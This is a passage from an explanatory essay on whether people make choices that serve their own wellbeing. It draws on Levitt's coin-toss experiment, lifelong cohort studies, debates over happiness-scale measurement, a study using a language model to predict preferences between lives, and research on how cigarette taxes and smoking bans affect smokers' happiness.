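At six months, 75 percent of people who had followed the coin replied, compared with 68 percent of those who had gone against it. Levitt calculates that this difference could account for 25 to 30 percent of the coin's apparent influence on large decisions at that point. In the invented example, heads might then have raised the share who changed by 9 points instead of 12, and the same gap in happiness would imply an effect of 0.2 / 0.09, or about 2.2 points. However, the extra replies could also distort the happiness gap, so it isn't clear which way the error goes.

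### Happier, or only saying so?

People who have made a large change, such as leaving a husband, have good reason to tell themselves that they are better off. Levitt therefore compared participants' own ratings with those of their friends, who had less at stake. Among the 323 participants with both ratings at six months, those who had made a large change rated themselves 1.3 points happier than those who hadn't, and the difference in their friends' ratings was 1.4 points. This gives little sign that participants exaggerated, though they may have convinced their friends that they were happier. There were too few ratings from friends to repeat the coin-based estimate with them.

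Levitt also asked participants at two months whether they had made the correct decision and whether they would make it again. People who made a change because of the coin toss were more likely to answer yes to both questions, whether the decision was large or small. For small decisions, the change improved their opinion of the decision without making them measurably happier. People who tried to break a bad habit, for example, were more likely to endorse the decision even though their estimated happiness was, if anything, lower.

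A researcher would see no reason to correct the small choices based on happiness, but would conclude from the hindsight answers that people should make more of these changes. The hindsight answers are harder to check because Levitt did not ask the friends whether the decision had been right, which he regrets. Making a decision can also change how a person later judges it.

### Present bias, caution or a bad forecast

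People willing to let a coin decide were presumably almost indifferent between the options. If they were judging their own happiness correctly, those who made a change because of the coin toss should have been about as happy, on average, as they would have been without it. They were about 2 points happier, which suggests that they had undervalued the change. Levitt concludes that people "may be excessively cautious" about life-changing choices.

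But several errors could have brought them to the coin. Suppose the office worker is thinking of leaving her job. If she has β = 0.7, and leaving would cost her 7 in upheaval now and bring 10 later, it is worth this much to her today:

−7 + 0.7 × 10 = 0

She is indifferent, so she tosses the coin, although leaving would gain her 3 under the long-run criterion. A colleague without present bias would lose 5 by leaving and gain 10, but he counts every loss double, so his total is 10 − 2 × 5 = 0 and he tosses the coin too. Another colleague faces the same loss of 7 and gain of 10 as the office worker but expects the new job to bring only 7, and so is also indifferent. All three are better off if they get heads.

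The timing of the effect fits present bias, which requires a cost that comes before the benefit. There was no clear gain at two months, when people might still be looking for work or getting used to living alone, but there was a large gain at six months. However, a change is disruptive at first whatever made someone hesitate, so the timing doesn't show that present bias was the reason. The two-month estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an early gain of more than a point. 80,000 Hours finds it suspicious that the early effects are almost absent when the later ones are so large.

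Participants also put off changes. At two months, fewer had made a change than their predictions implied. Of those who had been certain they would change, about 80 percent did so after heads and less than half after tails. By six months the shortfall had disappeared. Present bias often causes this kind of delay, but so does having to work out a notice period or find a flat.

If present bias were the main cause, we might expect gains from dieting and giving up bad habits, because putting these off is a familiar example of it. Levitt found a gain from dieting at two months, but it had mostly disappeared by six, and he found none from trying to break a habit. This is only weak evidence against present bias, because he recorded attempts, and many failed. Friends reported that only 21 percent of those who tried to break a habit had succeeded at two months. Any health benefits might also take years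 to appear.

Other experiments provide some independent evidence that people are cautious about change. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) describes a replication by Qinyu Xiao and colleagues of four scenarios from the classic study of status quo bias, which is a tendency to keep things as they are even when something else would be better. Three of the four showed the bias. In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2020) also found it in choices between money lotteries. It was strong enough that some people seemed to switch from avoiding risk to seeking it when the riskier lottery was the default. Present bias is unlikely to explain that switch. However, choosing a lottery in a laboratory is very different from deciding to end a marriage.

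Caution therefore seems the most natural explanation for Levitt's result, but his data can't rule out the other two. Someone may also knowingly give up happiness by staying in a marriage for the children's sake. Levitt did not measure how the changes affected children, partners or colleagues.

The result also may not hold for other people or over longer periods. Most participants came to the study through Freakonomics media, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All were struggling to decide, so the estimate does not apply to someone who is content in her job. Six months of follow-up is too short to show whether the gains last. Levitt takes the gains as evidence that people do not quickly return to their usual level of happiness, but he doubts that the same people would now give reliable answers, because they know the study's purpose and results.

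No one appears to have repeated the experiment. A new version could test whether poor forecasts explain the gap by asking participants before the toss how happy they expect to be in six months under each option. It could also ask some participants to decide now whether to make a change that would begin in three months. A present-biased person should be more willing to agree to that than to an immediate change, whereas someone who dislikes change for its own sake should hesitate over both.

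## Cohort studies that follow whole lives

Levitt could follow people for only six months after their coin toss. A cohort study follows the same people for decades, often from birth, so it can record outcomes that take most of a lifetime to appear, such as heart disease, bankruptcy or a long marriage. But the participants choose whether to smoke or marry, so selection can distort comparisons between those who do and those who don't.

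Researchers infer values from these studies by measuring how strongly each circumstance is linked to a later good outcome, often life satisfaction. If people with partners are much more satisfied than single people, while rich people are only slightly more satisfied than poor people, a partner seems to matter more than money. Someone who leaves a partner for a better-paid job then appears to have chosen against her own interests. That conclusion depends on what caused the link and on what people mean when they say they are satisfied.

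### Lives recorded from childhood

The Harvard Study of Adult Development began in 1938 with 268 Harvard students and later added 456 boys from poor parts of Boston. For the rest of the men's lives, researchers sent them questionnaires, collected their medical records and interviewed them. Robert Waldinger, the study's director, reports that men who were more satisfied with their relationships at 50 were healthier at 80, and that this satisfaction predicted their health better than cholesterol did. But the groups were small and entirely male, and a man who is in good health or good spirits at 50 may find it easier to keep his friends.

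*A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues, 2011) used a more representative group of 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, between April 1972 and March 1973. Researchers assessed them eleven times between the ages of 3 and 32, and 96 percent of those still alive took part at 32. Teachers, parents, observers and the children themselves reported on self-control, such as whether a child was restless, acted before thinking or gave up easily. At 32, the participants had medical examinations and blood tests, and the researchers searched official records and questioned people who knew them well.

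Children with less self-control grew into adults with worse health, more addiction, more money problems and more criminal convictions, even after the researchers controlled for IQ and social class. About 43 percent of the fifth with the least self-control had a conviction by age 32, compared with about 13 percent of the fifth with the most. Outcomes improved with self-control across the whole range, even among children who were already above average. *The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study*, an overview of the project's first forty years, reports that childhood self-control also predicts life satisfaction.

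According to a fact sheet that Duke University (2011) issued with the paper, part of the gap is due to mistakes in adolescence, such as starting to smoke, having an unplanned baby or leaving school without qualifications. A fifteen-year-old who starts smoking seems to reveal that she cares little about her health at 32, but an outcome-based correction would cast doubt on that. However, participants who avoided all three mistakes still did worse if they had low self-control as children. Something else about these children may therefore have caused both the mistakes and the poor outcomes, in which case the outcomes overstate the harm the mistakes did.

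Britain has similar studies of people born in 1958 and 1970, each starting with about 17,000 babies born in a single week. *Childhood Self-Control Predicts Smoking Throughout Life* (Daly, Egan and colleagues, 2016) analysed 21,132 members of the two cohorts. Children whose teachers rated them low in self-control were more likely to smoke as adults, and the data tracked their smoking to age 42 in one cohort and 55 in the other.

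Andrew Clark, Richard Layard and colleagues relied heavily on the 1970 cohort in *The Origins of Happiness* (2018). They estimated how adults' life satisfaction varied with their income, education, work, criminal record, partnership, and physical and emotional health. Emotional health had the largest weight, roughly 0.2, compared with roughly 0.1 each for income and having a partner. A weight of 0.1 means that, with the other circumstances held fixed, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) in the circumstance goes with a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in satisfaction. Emotional health at 16 also predicted adult satisfaction better than exam results did. But anxious people may report both poor emotional health and low satisfaction, so part of the large weight may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice.

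### What one marshmallow can predict

The Dunedin researchers combined many observations of each child, while the marshmallow test, which the psychologist Walter Mischel made famous, relies on a single choice. A child of about four can eat a small treat immediately or wait for the researcher to return with a larger one. Mischel's early follow-ups linked longer waits to higher exam scores in adolescence and lower body weight in adulthood.

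In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) tried the analysis on a more varied group of American children. Among those whose mothers had not completed college, longer waits predicted higher achievement at 15, but the link was half as strong as in the original studies. It shrank by a further two-thirds when the researchers controlled for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. Links with behaviour at 15 were much smaller and rarely statistically significant.

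The marshmallow test is even worse at predicting adult outcomes. A team that included Mischel followed the original children into their 40s. UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test's Predictive Powers* reports that their waiting times failed to predict about a dozen outcomes, including net worth, expensive debt, exercise and smoking. Their average net worth was $1.8 million, so the result might not apply to less wealthy people. But PsyPost's *An iconic psychology test just took a massive hit to its credibility* reports that Sperber and Watts reached a similar conclusion with 702 mostly middle-class Americans. Those who had waited longer had slightly more education and a slightly lower body mass index at 26 (correlations of 0.17 and −0.17), but almost every link with adult outcomes became statistically insignificant once the researchers controlled for background.

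Broader ratings of behaviour predicted adult outcomes better than waiting time did in the same American cohort, where Koepp and colleagues (2023) found much the same pattern as in Dunedin. How long a child waits depends on her self-control, but also on how hungry she is and whether she trusts the adult to come back. Suppose waiting time correlates at 0.4 with lasting self-control, which correlates at 0.3 with adult health. If waiting has no other connection with health, its correlation with health will be only 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

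Even if children who wait longer reliably did better later in life, that would not show that teaching children to wait would improve their lives. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings*, Watts predicts that any programme that changes children's ability to delay gratification, but not their broader abilities, would have very small effects.

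Surveys of adults also connect impatience to outcomes, though less directly. Bradford, Courtemanche and colleagues (2014), in *Time Preferences and Consumer Behavior*, estimated β and δ for 1,325 Americans from choices between sooner and later payments, some of them real. The average β was 0.94, but about a quarter of people had a β above 1, meaning they gave extra weight to the future. People with a lower β reported worse health and were more likely to smoke and binge drink. Kennedy (2019), in *Subjective Wellbeing and the Discount Rate*, found that people in Britain who discounted future money heavily were less satisfied with life but more likely to expect to be happier later. Both surveys took place at a single time, so they cannot show whether impatience made people's lives worse or resulted from hardship.

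### Turning life satisfaction into weights

A regression estimates how much each circumstance adds to life satisfaction when the others stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher finds the following on a scale from 0 to 10:

life satisfaction = constant + 0.6 × partner + 0.2 × ln(income) + other circumstances + error

Here "partner" is 1 for someone who has a partner and 0 for someone who doesn't. The natural logarithm, ln, makes equal percentage rises in income count equally. Doubling anyone's income therefore adds 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.14 points. To value a partner in money, the researcher looks for the multiple of income, k, that would add as much satisfaction as a partner does:

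0.2 × ln(k) = 0.6, so k = e^(0.6/0.2) = e³ ≈ 20

A single person would need an income of about $800,000 to be as satisfied as someone with a partner and an income of $40,000. If the weight on income were 0.4 instead, the single person would need e^1.5, or about 4.5, times the partnered person's income, which is about $180,000.

The difference can determine whether a choice looks like a mistake. Suppose the office worker gets an offer of five times her salary in a city where her partner refuses to live. Losing her partner would subtract 0.6 points. With a weight of 0.2 on income, the raise would add only 0.32 points, so she should stay. With a weight of 0.4, it would add 0.64, which narrowly favors going. If she accepts the job, a researcher using the lower weight would conclude that she had overvalued money.

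The weights in *The Origins of Happiness* need converting before they can be used this way. Suppose income and partnership each have a weight of 0.1 in standard deviations, and log income has a standard deviation of 0.6. If 80 percent of people have partners, the standard deviation of partnership is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Gaining a partner then adds 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, while one unit of log income adds 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17. The ratio is 1.5, so gaining a partner is again worth about as much as multiplying income by 4.5, even though the two standardized weights are equal.

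Confounding occurs when something else affects both a circumstance and the outcome, and it can distort either weight. Better-paid jobs often involve longer hours. If long hours make people less satisfied and the researcher leaves them out of the regression, the weight on income will be too low. Cheerful people may find partners more easily and would be more satisfied even if they were single, which would make the weight on partnership too high. The table shows how much such errors could matter.

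| Weight on a partner | Weight on log income | Income multiple that equals a partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

If the true weights are 0.3 for having a partner and 0.4 for income, doubling the first and halving the second raises the value of a partner from about twice a person's income to twenty times it. The errors grow so quickly because the ratio of the weights is an exponent.

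Adding more circumstances to the regression does not always help. If money makes people happier partly by improving their health, a regression that holds health fixed leaves out that benefit. A researcher could then estimate a weight of 0.2 for income when its full effect was 0.4. This is a particular problem when researchers put income, partnership and health into one regression and read each weight as the full value of that circumstance.

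### Comparing siblings, and people with themselves

Comparing siblings removes the influence of anything they share. If a researcher writes the satisfaction equation for each of two sisters and subtracts one equation from the other, the effects of their parents' income and neighbourhood cancel out.

Moffitt and colleagues compared the twins in 500 non-identical British pairs. The twin with less self-control at five was more likely to have started smoking by 12, to do badly at school and to behave antisocially. Family poverty cannot explain these differences, because both twins grew up in the same home. Duke University concludes that self-control is important apart from everything siblings share. But non-identical twins differ in many of their genes, and one may have had a worse teacher or been ill more often. The comparison also stopped at 12, so it supports the link with early smoking and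 schooling more directly than the link with adult health and money.

A within-person comparison goes further by subtracting each person's own average. It compares a person's satisfaction when she has a partner with her satisfaction when she doesn't, so a lasting cheerful temperament or a habit of giving high scores cancels out. Causes that change over time do not cancel out. Someone who recovers from depression may become more satisfied and then meet a partner, and the regression would attribute the gain to the partner. The comparison can also miss the value of circumstances that people have always had, or overvalue changes that they soon get used to.

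Within-person comparisons can also make errors in the data more harmful. Suppose the variance of log income, which is the square of its standard deviation, has three parts: 0.30 from lasting differences between people, 0.05 from real changes over time, and 0.05 from people misreporting their income. Random misreporting shrinks the weight on income in proportion to its share of the variance. If the true weight is 0.4, the two methods would give:

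Between people: 0.4 × 0.35/0.40 = 0.35

Within people: 0.4 × 0.05/0.10 = 0.20

Subtracting each person's average removes lasting differences between people but not the misreporting of income. Suppose the weight on having a partner is correctly estimated at 0.6. Comparing people with each other then gives a partner the same value as multiplying income by about 5.5, close to the true 4.5, while comparing each person with themselves over time gives 20. A researcher who wants to remove the effects of temperament therefore also needs accurate income data, such as tax records.

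### Whether happiness scores can be averaged

These calculations treat a move from 4 to 5 as equal to a move from 8 to 9, although the answers show only that 9 is better than 8. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang criticise this assumption in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019).

Suppose a happiness survey offers the answers 1, 2 and 3. Everyone in one town answers 2. In another town, 40 percent answer 1 and 60 percent answer 3, for an average of 2.2, so the second town seems happier. But if the three answers correspond to true happiness of 0, 3 and 4, the first town has an average of 3 and the second has an average of only 2.4.

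Bond and Lang's objection holds even if one town has more people at the top of the scale and fewer at the bottom. Everyone above a certain level gives the top answer, so the other town's few very happy people could be much happier than the survey can record. To get around this, researchers usually assume that true happiness follows a bell curve. But Bond and Lang show that if happiness is more spread out in one group than the other, stretching the scale can reverse which group has the higher average. They re-examined nine well-known findings and concluded that none could be established without further assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

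Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik reply that many reversals are impossible or implausible. If having a partner raises the share of people who answer at least 2, the share who answer at least 3, and so on up the scale, no renumbering of the answers can make its weight negative, because the weight is the sum of these effects, each multiplied by the positive distance between neighbouring answers. In German data, they found that researchers could reverse few of the standard results without assuming that people use the scale very unevenly.

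Their argument gives stronger support for the direction of an effect than for its value in money. Suppose having a partner raises the share of people who answer above each satisfaction cut-off by 6 percentage points, while one unit of log income raises it by 4 points at the lower cut-offs and 2 at the higher ones. Depending on the spacing of the answers, the ratio of the partner weight to the income weight can be anywhere from 6/4 = 1.5 to 6/2 = 3. A partner certainly makes people more satisfied in this example, but could be worth as much as multiplying income by anywhere from 4.5 to 20.

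Another reply, from Le-Yu Chen and colleagues, is to compare medians. Stretching a scale changes the average but not who is in the middle, so the group with the higher median still has it afterwards. This avoids part of the problem, though medians don't measure how the average person fares.

Kaiser and Andrew Oswald tested satisfaction scores against behaviour in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), using four decades of data on tens of thousands of people in three countries. The less satisfied people were with a job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it later, and the relationship was nearly linear. A single satisfaction score was also a better predictor than a combined set of economic and social variables.

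This is good evidence that people's scores mean something and aren't wildly uneven in their spacing. It does not prove that each step on the scale is an equal amount of happiness, since the chance of leaving a job might not rise evenly with misery. Using departures to validate the scores also treats choices as the standard, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to use the scores to correct choices.

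### What people have in mind when they answer

Even if the scale is sound, people may interpret a question differently from the researcher. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked people how they arrived at their answers. In a first survey of about 3,000 Americans, the typical respondent took under 13 seconds to answer the wellbeing question. In a second, 1,497 people showed what they thought each question was about by dividing 100 points between periods of their lives, and then between themselves and others.

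For standard questions about happiness and life satisfaction, only about half of the points went to the past week. Most of the rest went to earlier periods, and 11 to 14 percent went to the future. If each answer covered only the present, a cohort study could add up answers over the years to approximate a whole life, but if each also covers the past, the sum counts the same good or bad years several times. A question about happiness yesterday was clearer, with 88 percent of the points on the past week.

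People also consider their families when they rate their wellbeing. They gave 72 percent of the points to themselves when rating their life satisfaction, but only 40 percent to themselves and 54 percent to their family when the question asked about the wellbeing of "you and your family". A parent who works long hours to pay for a child's education might therefore look worse off on one question than on the other.

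People aged 18 to 35 also put about 10 points more on the past week than people over 55, so part of any change in satisfaction with age may come from how people read the question. People were describing their own thinking and may be wrong about it, but their answers changed in sensible ways with the wording. This suggests that researchers could get clearer measures by asking more precise questions.

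Other evidence shows that people knowingly choose things that they don't expect to make them happiest. Benjamin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some of them asked graduating medical students how they had ranked hospital training programmes and how happy they expected to be in each. The students usually preferred the programme that they expected to make them happiest, but they also cared about prestige and career prospects beyond any effect on expected happiness. The correlations between the weights behind the rankings and those behind expected wellbeing were between 0.69 and 0.85. Bad forecasting cannot explain the gap, because the comparison uses the students' own forecasts. Some of the students may have overvalued prestige, but a happiness score alone cannot show that they did.

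### Asking people for the weights

Researchers can also ask people directly which trade-offs they would make. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Do People Want?* for 126 aspects of life, from sleep to the happiness of one's family. Participants first rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100, a fine scale chosen partly in response to the problem that Bond and Lang raised. They then chose between options such as gaining 2 points of health or 8 points of status, with everything else unchanged. Someone who picks health values a point of health more than four times as much as a point of status.

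The researchers collected over a million choices from 3,358 Americans and based their main estimates on the 896 who had answered about every aspect. Family wellbeing, financial security and health had the highest weights, typically 5 to 20 times the average. For parents, their children's health had 67 times the average weight. Satisfaction with one's own life had only about twice the average weight, and status ranked near the bottom.

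*The Origins of Happiness* also gives health a large weight, but we have reason to expect differences on other factors. Few people have a seriously ill child at any one time, so illness in the family explains little of the variation in satisfaction across a cohort, however much it affects those parents. Financial security also differs from income, since a well-paid person can still worry about losing her job.

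The low weight on life satisfaction counts against using it as the only measure of a good life. But the comparison is a little unfair, because participants had to imagine being more satisfied while their health, family and finances stayed the same. Many people probably care about satisfaction mainly as a sign that those things are going well.

The choices were also hypothetical, and people may have answered in ways that made them look good. A separate survey measured how embarrassed people would be to admit each desire, and this embarrassment explained about 15 percent of the variation in the weights. Removing its influence barely changed the ranking. The participants were online workers rather than a representative sample, and the weights describe small changes from what people already have. Older people, for instance, put a higher weight on physical health, probably because they have less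 of it.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked people to choose between whole lives instead. Each participant read pairs of life stories, which covered topics from career and family to cause of death, and chose the one they would prefer for themselves. The researchers randomly varied income, age at death and some other details, so confounding could not distort the weights on them. They then divided the other weights by the weight on log income, as in the partner example. A story with a value of 0.5 is as attractive as the average story would be with about 1.65 (e^0.5) times the income.

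When people saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 percent of the time, and two different people agreed on only 61 percent of pairs. If some people choose at random, all the weights shrink by the same proportion and their ratios stay the same. But family relationships stayed fixed within each story, so the study gives no separate value for a partner to compare with the regression's 4.5 or 20.

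The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, before publishing the human results. Its choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.36 compared with 0.22, partly because the model was more consistent. The researchers estimate that it picked the story most people truly preferred in 86 to 92 percent of pairs. When it answered without reasoning first, the values it put on a longer life and on avoiding hardship at work were within 50 percent of the human values. With reasoning, it predicted choices better but matched these values less closely, and it put significantly more value on a longer life than people did.

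Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that people's writing may sometimes be a better guide to their preferences than behaviour influenced by temptation. But the writing may contain the same mistakes, and the researchers concede that they cannot yet tell whether the model has learned preferences or biases. The model also did not improve meaningfully when they gave it a person's age, family situation and attitudes to money, work and risk. It might help estimate what a typical American would pay for a longer life, but it could not determine whether the office worker should take the job.

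## Cigarette taxes and the happiness of smokers

When a state raises its cigarette tax, the price rises for every smoker there, regardless of temperament or upbringing, so tax increases can serve as natural experiments. A tax should make smokers worse off if they enjoy cigarettes enough to accept the harm, but a tax that gets them to smoke less might make them better off if they smoke because the pleasure is immediate and the harm is decades away.

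### Three theories of addiction

In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed the theory of rational addiction, in which smokers carry out a consistent plan. Every cigarette adds to a stock of addiction, which makes life worse on the whole but makes the next cigarette more satisfying. The smoker foresees this, has no present bias (β = 1) and smokes as much as she thinks worthwhile. A tax can only hurt her because, as Gruber and Mullainathan point out in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2002), she could have smoked less without the tax if that would have made her better off.

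Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi kept the stock of addiction but assumed present bias (a β below 1), so their smoker keeps putting off her plan to cut down. If she knows this, she may welcome a tax as a commitment device. They estimated that a pack does the smoker more than $35 of harm by shortening her life, so that even a mild present bias would justify a tax of well over $1 a pack.

Ignoring accumulated addiction, suppose the office worker and her colleague each buy 300 packs a year. Each pack will do her $35 of harm, but with β = 0.7, she counts only 0.7 × $35 = $24.50 of it when she buys. Her colleague has β = 1, and each pack will do him only $24.50 of harm, perhaps because heart disease doesn't run in his family. When a tax adds $1 to the price, each of them gives up 30 packs a year and pays $270 more for the other 270.

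At the old price, those 30 packs had each seemed worth about 50 cents more than they cost, on average. The colleague loses that 50 cents on every pack he gives up. The office worker loses it too, but she also avoids $10.50 per pack in harm that she had ignored.

Office worker: 30 × (10.50 − 0.50) − 270 = +$30

Colleague: 30 × (0 − 0.50) − 270 = −$285

As with the pizza, their purchases don't show which of them the tax helped. The gain depends on a strong bias. If the office worker had β = 0.9 and bought the same number of packs, she would have ignored only $3.50 of harm on each, and the tax would cost her $180 on balance. The formula for the full model, given in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being* (Leicester and Levell, 2016), has the same two parts, the extra cost of smoking and a commitment benefit that grows as β falls and as people cut down more.

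Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published a third theory in 2004, in which cues trigger addiction. In a "cold" state, a smoker follows her long-term plans. Seeing a friend light up in a pub can put her into a "hot" state, in which she smokes at any price she can afford. A tax then makes her relapses more expensive without preventing them, whereas a ban on smoking in pubs removes the cue. Leicester and Levell add that this holds only in simple versions of the theory. If a high price weakens the craving, a tax can help here too.

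| Theory | Effect of a higher tax on smokers | Effect of a ban in bars and workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Worse off | Worse off |
| Present bias that smokers recognise | Better off if the bias is strong enough | Better off if the bias is strong enough |
| Cue-triggered addiction | Worse off | Better off if the ban removes enough cues |

Smokers cut down after a tax rise under all three theories. Gruber and Kőszegi also found that smokers respond to price rises before they take effect. But this shows only that smokers look ahead, which they do under both the rational and the present-biased theories.

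### Smokers who say they want to stop

Smokers' own statements give some support to present bias. Gruber and Mullainathan cite a survey in which eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 percent had quit by then. The forecasts of those who smoked more than a pack a day did not predict who would quit. Of those who had expected to stop, 74 percent were still smoking, compared with 72 percent of those who had expected to continue.

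Smokers also bet with friends that they will quit, or announce that they are quitting so that a relapse will embarrass them. They would have no reason to make relapsing worse for themselves if they always stuck to their plans.

But a smoker who wishes to stop does not always lack self-control. Leicester and Levell describe versions of rational addiction in which people start smoking without knowing how easily they will become addicted. Those who become addicted easily regret having started, yet continuing may now be their best choice because quitting is so painful. Some smokers may also say they want to quit because they think they ought to. Present bias better explains why people plan to quit and then fail than either of these accounts does.

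The seniors' forecasts suggest that many smokers are naive about their bias, which complicates any test that uses happiness. A naive smoker believes she will quit next year anyway, so she sees a tax only as a cost and may report being less happy, even if it improves her life by the long-run criterion. Only a smoker who expects to give in to temptation has reason to welcome the tax.

### Matching taxes to happiness surveys

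Since the theories differ on whether taxes make smokers happier, Gruber and Mullainathan looked at people's reports of their own wellbeing. They matched each person in two national surveys to the cigarette tax in her state or province at the time. In the American survey, 36,421 people reported between 1973 and 1998 whether they were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. In the Canadian survey, a total of 100,663 people answered a similar question across seven separate years between 1985 and 1998.

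The researchers could not simply track the happiness of smokers, because a tax changes who smokes. If the happiest smokers quit after a tax rise, the average happiness of the remaining smokers falls even though nobody has become less happy. They therefore estimated each person's probability of smoking from characteristics such as age, sex, education, income, marital status and churchgoing. People who quit because of the tax still count as likely smokers, so the comparison includes any benefit to them.

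The last step was to see whether likely smokers' answers changed more than other people's when the tax changed. In simplified form, they estimated:

chance of being unhappy = a × tax + b × probability of smoking + c × (tax × probability of smoking) + other circumstances

The equation also adjusts for lasting differences between states and for national changes from year to year. The test depends on c, which does not change if a recession or a new state programme affects the happiness of likely and unlikely smokers in a state equally.

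In the American data, c was −0.156, with the tax measured in dollars. A tax rise of 10 cents would therefore reduce the share of smokers who are "not too happy" by about 1.6 percentage points relative to non-smokers, from a starting level of about 15 percent. In Canada, a tax rise of 10 Canadian cents reduced unhappiness by about 0.5 points, from about 6 percent. In the United States, taxes did not significantly increase the share of likely smokers who called themselves very happy.

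These effects are suspiciously large. Gruber and Mullainathan calculated that a 50-cent tax would reduce an American smoker's chance of being unhappy as much as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest. They warn that their income estimates may be unreliable, and the tax's estimated effect relative to income was smaller in their later work. Their 2002 figures imply that a tax of about 26 cents does as much as moving from the poorest quarter to the next-poorest. Leicester and Levell report that the equivalent tax is $1.60 in the version published in 2005. In 2002 Gruber and Mullainathan wrote that higher taxes improve welfare, but in the published version they conclude only that the effects are far more complicated than simple rational models predict.

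Gruber and Mullainathan tested several other explanations. If smokers were happier because of how the state used the revenue, other taxes should have had a similar effect, but taxes on petrol, alcohol and general sales did not. If the benefit went to people who live with smokers, it should have been largest for married women. This was true in the United States, but in Canada the benefit was largest for single men.

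Timing is a harder problem, because a rational smoker who quits over a tax could also report being happier later. She suffers withdrawal first and feels better afterwards, even if the later gain isn't worth the earlier pain to her. A gain in happiness therefore counts against rational addiction only if it comes quickly. The Canadian surveys were large enough for a rough test of this. From one survey to the next, a tax rise of one Canadian dollar went with a fall in unhappiness of 4.4 percentage points among the quarter of people most likely to smoke, and an insignificant 0.9 points among the quarter least likely to. But the surveys were one to five years apart, which is long enough for withdrawal to pass.

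### The opposite result in Europe

In *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2015) applied a similar method to 629,930 people in 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011. They found that higher cigarette prices made likely smokers less satisfied with their lives. A 50 percent price rise lowered the life satisfaction of someone certain to smoke by about 0.09 points on a four-point scale and had no detectable effect on someone certain not to smoke.

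The result is weaker for the people in the data, none of whom was certain to smoke. Among the quarter most likely to smoke, the same price rise lowered satisfaction by about 0.04 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero but is clearly worse than the result for the quarter least likely to smoke.

Odermatt and Stutzer also studied bans on smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars, which European governments introduced on 30 different dates. On average, the bans had no clear effect on the satisfaction of likely smokers. To identify smokers with weak self-control, the researchers used surveys from 2006 and 2009, in which about 30 percent of smokers had tried to quit in the past year and failed. A full ban raised satisfaction by about 0.09 points among the people who most resembled this group. Higher prices appeared to hurt them about as much as they hurt other smokers.

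This is the pattern that cue-triggered addiction predicts. In 2006, people in countries with a full ban were about 29 percentage points less likely to breathe other people's smoke in restaurants and bars, while higher prices were not associated with such a reduction. So bans probably did remove cues. The evidence that they made would-be quitters more satisfied is weaker. When Odermatt and Stutzer allowed each group in each country to have its own trend in satisfaction, the estimate fell to about 0.05 points and was no longer statistically significant.

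Statistical method alone does not explain the disagreement with Gruber and Mullainathan. Odermatt and Stutzer repeated their analysis with taxes instead of prices, with only the lowest satisfaction rating as the outcome, and with a similar way of predicting who smokes. None of these changes produced a benefit from taxes. They speculate that smoking may carry more stigma in North America, so that people there gain more from quitting.

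### Britain, and the United States again

Leicester and Levell had better information about who smoked, because the British Household Panel Survey interviewed the same people every year. They identified those who smoked in 1991 and followed them until 2008. British cigarette taxes, adjusted for inflation, rose from £2.32 a pack in 1993 to £3.81 in 2000. They measured wellbeing with 12 questions about distress, confidence and happiness, combined into a score from 0 to 36.

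For each extra £1 of tax, the 1991 smokers gained about 0.14 points of wellbeing relative to non-smokers, a small gain given that scores typically differ between people by about 5 points. Non-smokers' wellbeing fell by about 1 point for each £1 of tax, so smokers' wellbeing still fell by about 0.84 points. Odermatt and Stutzer object that this leaves the net effect on smokers unclear. But everyone in Britain faced the same tax, so it's hard to tell whether the general decline had anything to do with cigarettes.

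Scotland banned smoking in public places in March 2006, about a year before England and Wales. Leicester and Levell compared smokers on either side of the border during that year and found no significant effect of the ban on their wellbeing. Unlike Odermatt and Stutzer, they did not look separately at people who had tried to quit. English and Welsh smokers also knew a ban was coming and may already have begun to adjust.

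Later American evidence is closer to the European result on taxes. Callison, Nikaj and Zhao (2018), in *Do Cigarette Taxes and Smoke-Free Air Laws Affect Subjective Well-Being?*, used a large health survey from 2005 to 2010 and found that smokers reported lower life satisfaction after tax rises and after smoking bans in bars and restaurants. The declines began before the policies took effect and were mostly temporary. In another abstract for the same paper, smokers who had tried to quit in the past year were better off after such bans, but the evidence on how taxes affected them was mixed. Both abstracts summarize conference papers, and the first describes its results as preliminary, but they agree with the European study about would-be quitters.

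### Why the studies disagree

Predicting who smokes instead of observing it may be part of the answer. Leicester and Levell tried both methods on the same British data. A £1 tax raised the relative wellbeing of someone certain to smoke by 0.67 points under the prediction method, more than four times the estimate for people who had actually smoked in 1991. If likely smokers responded differently only because of smoking, the two estimates should be close. But the larger estimate is so imprecise that chance could just about explain the gap.

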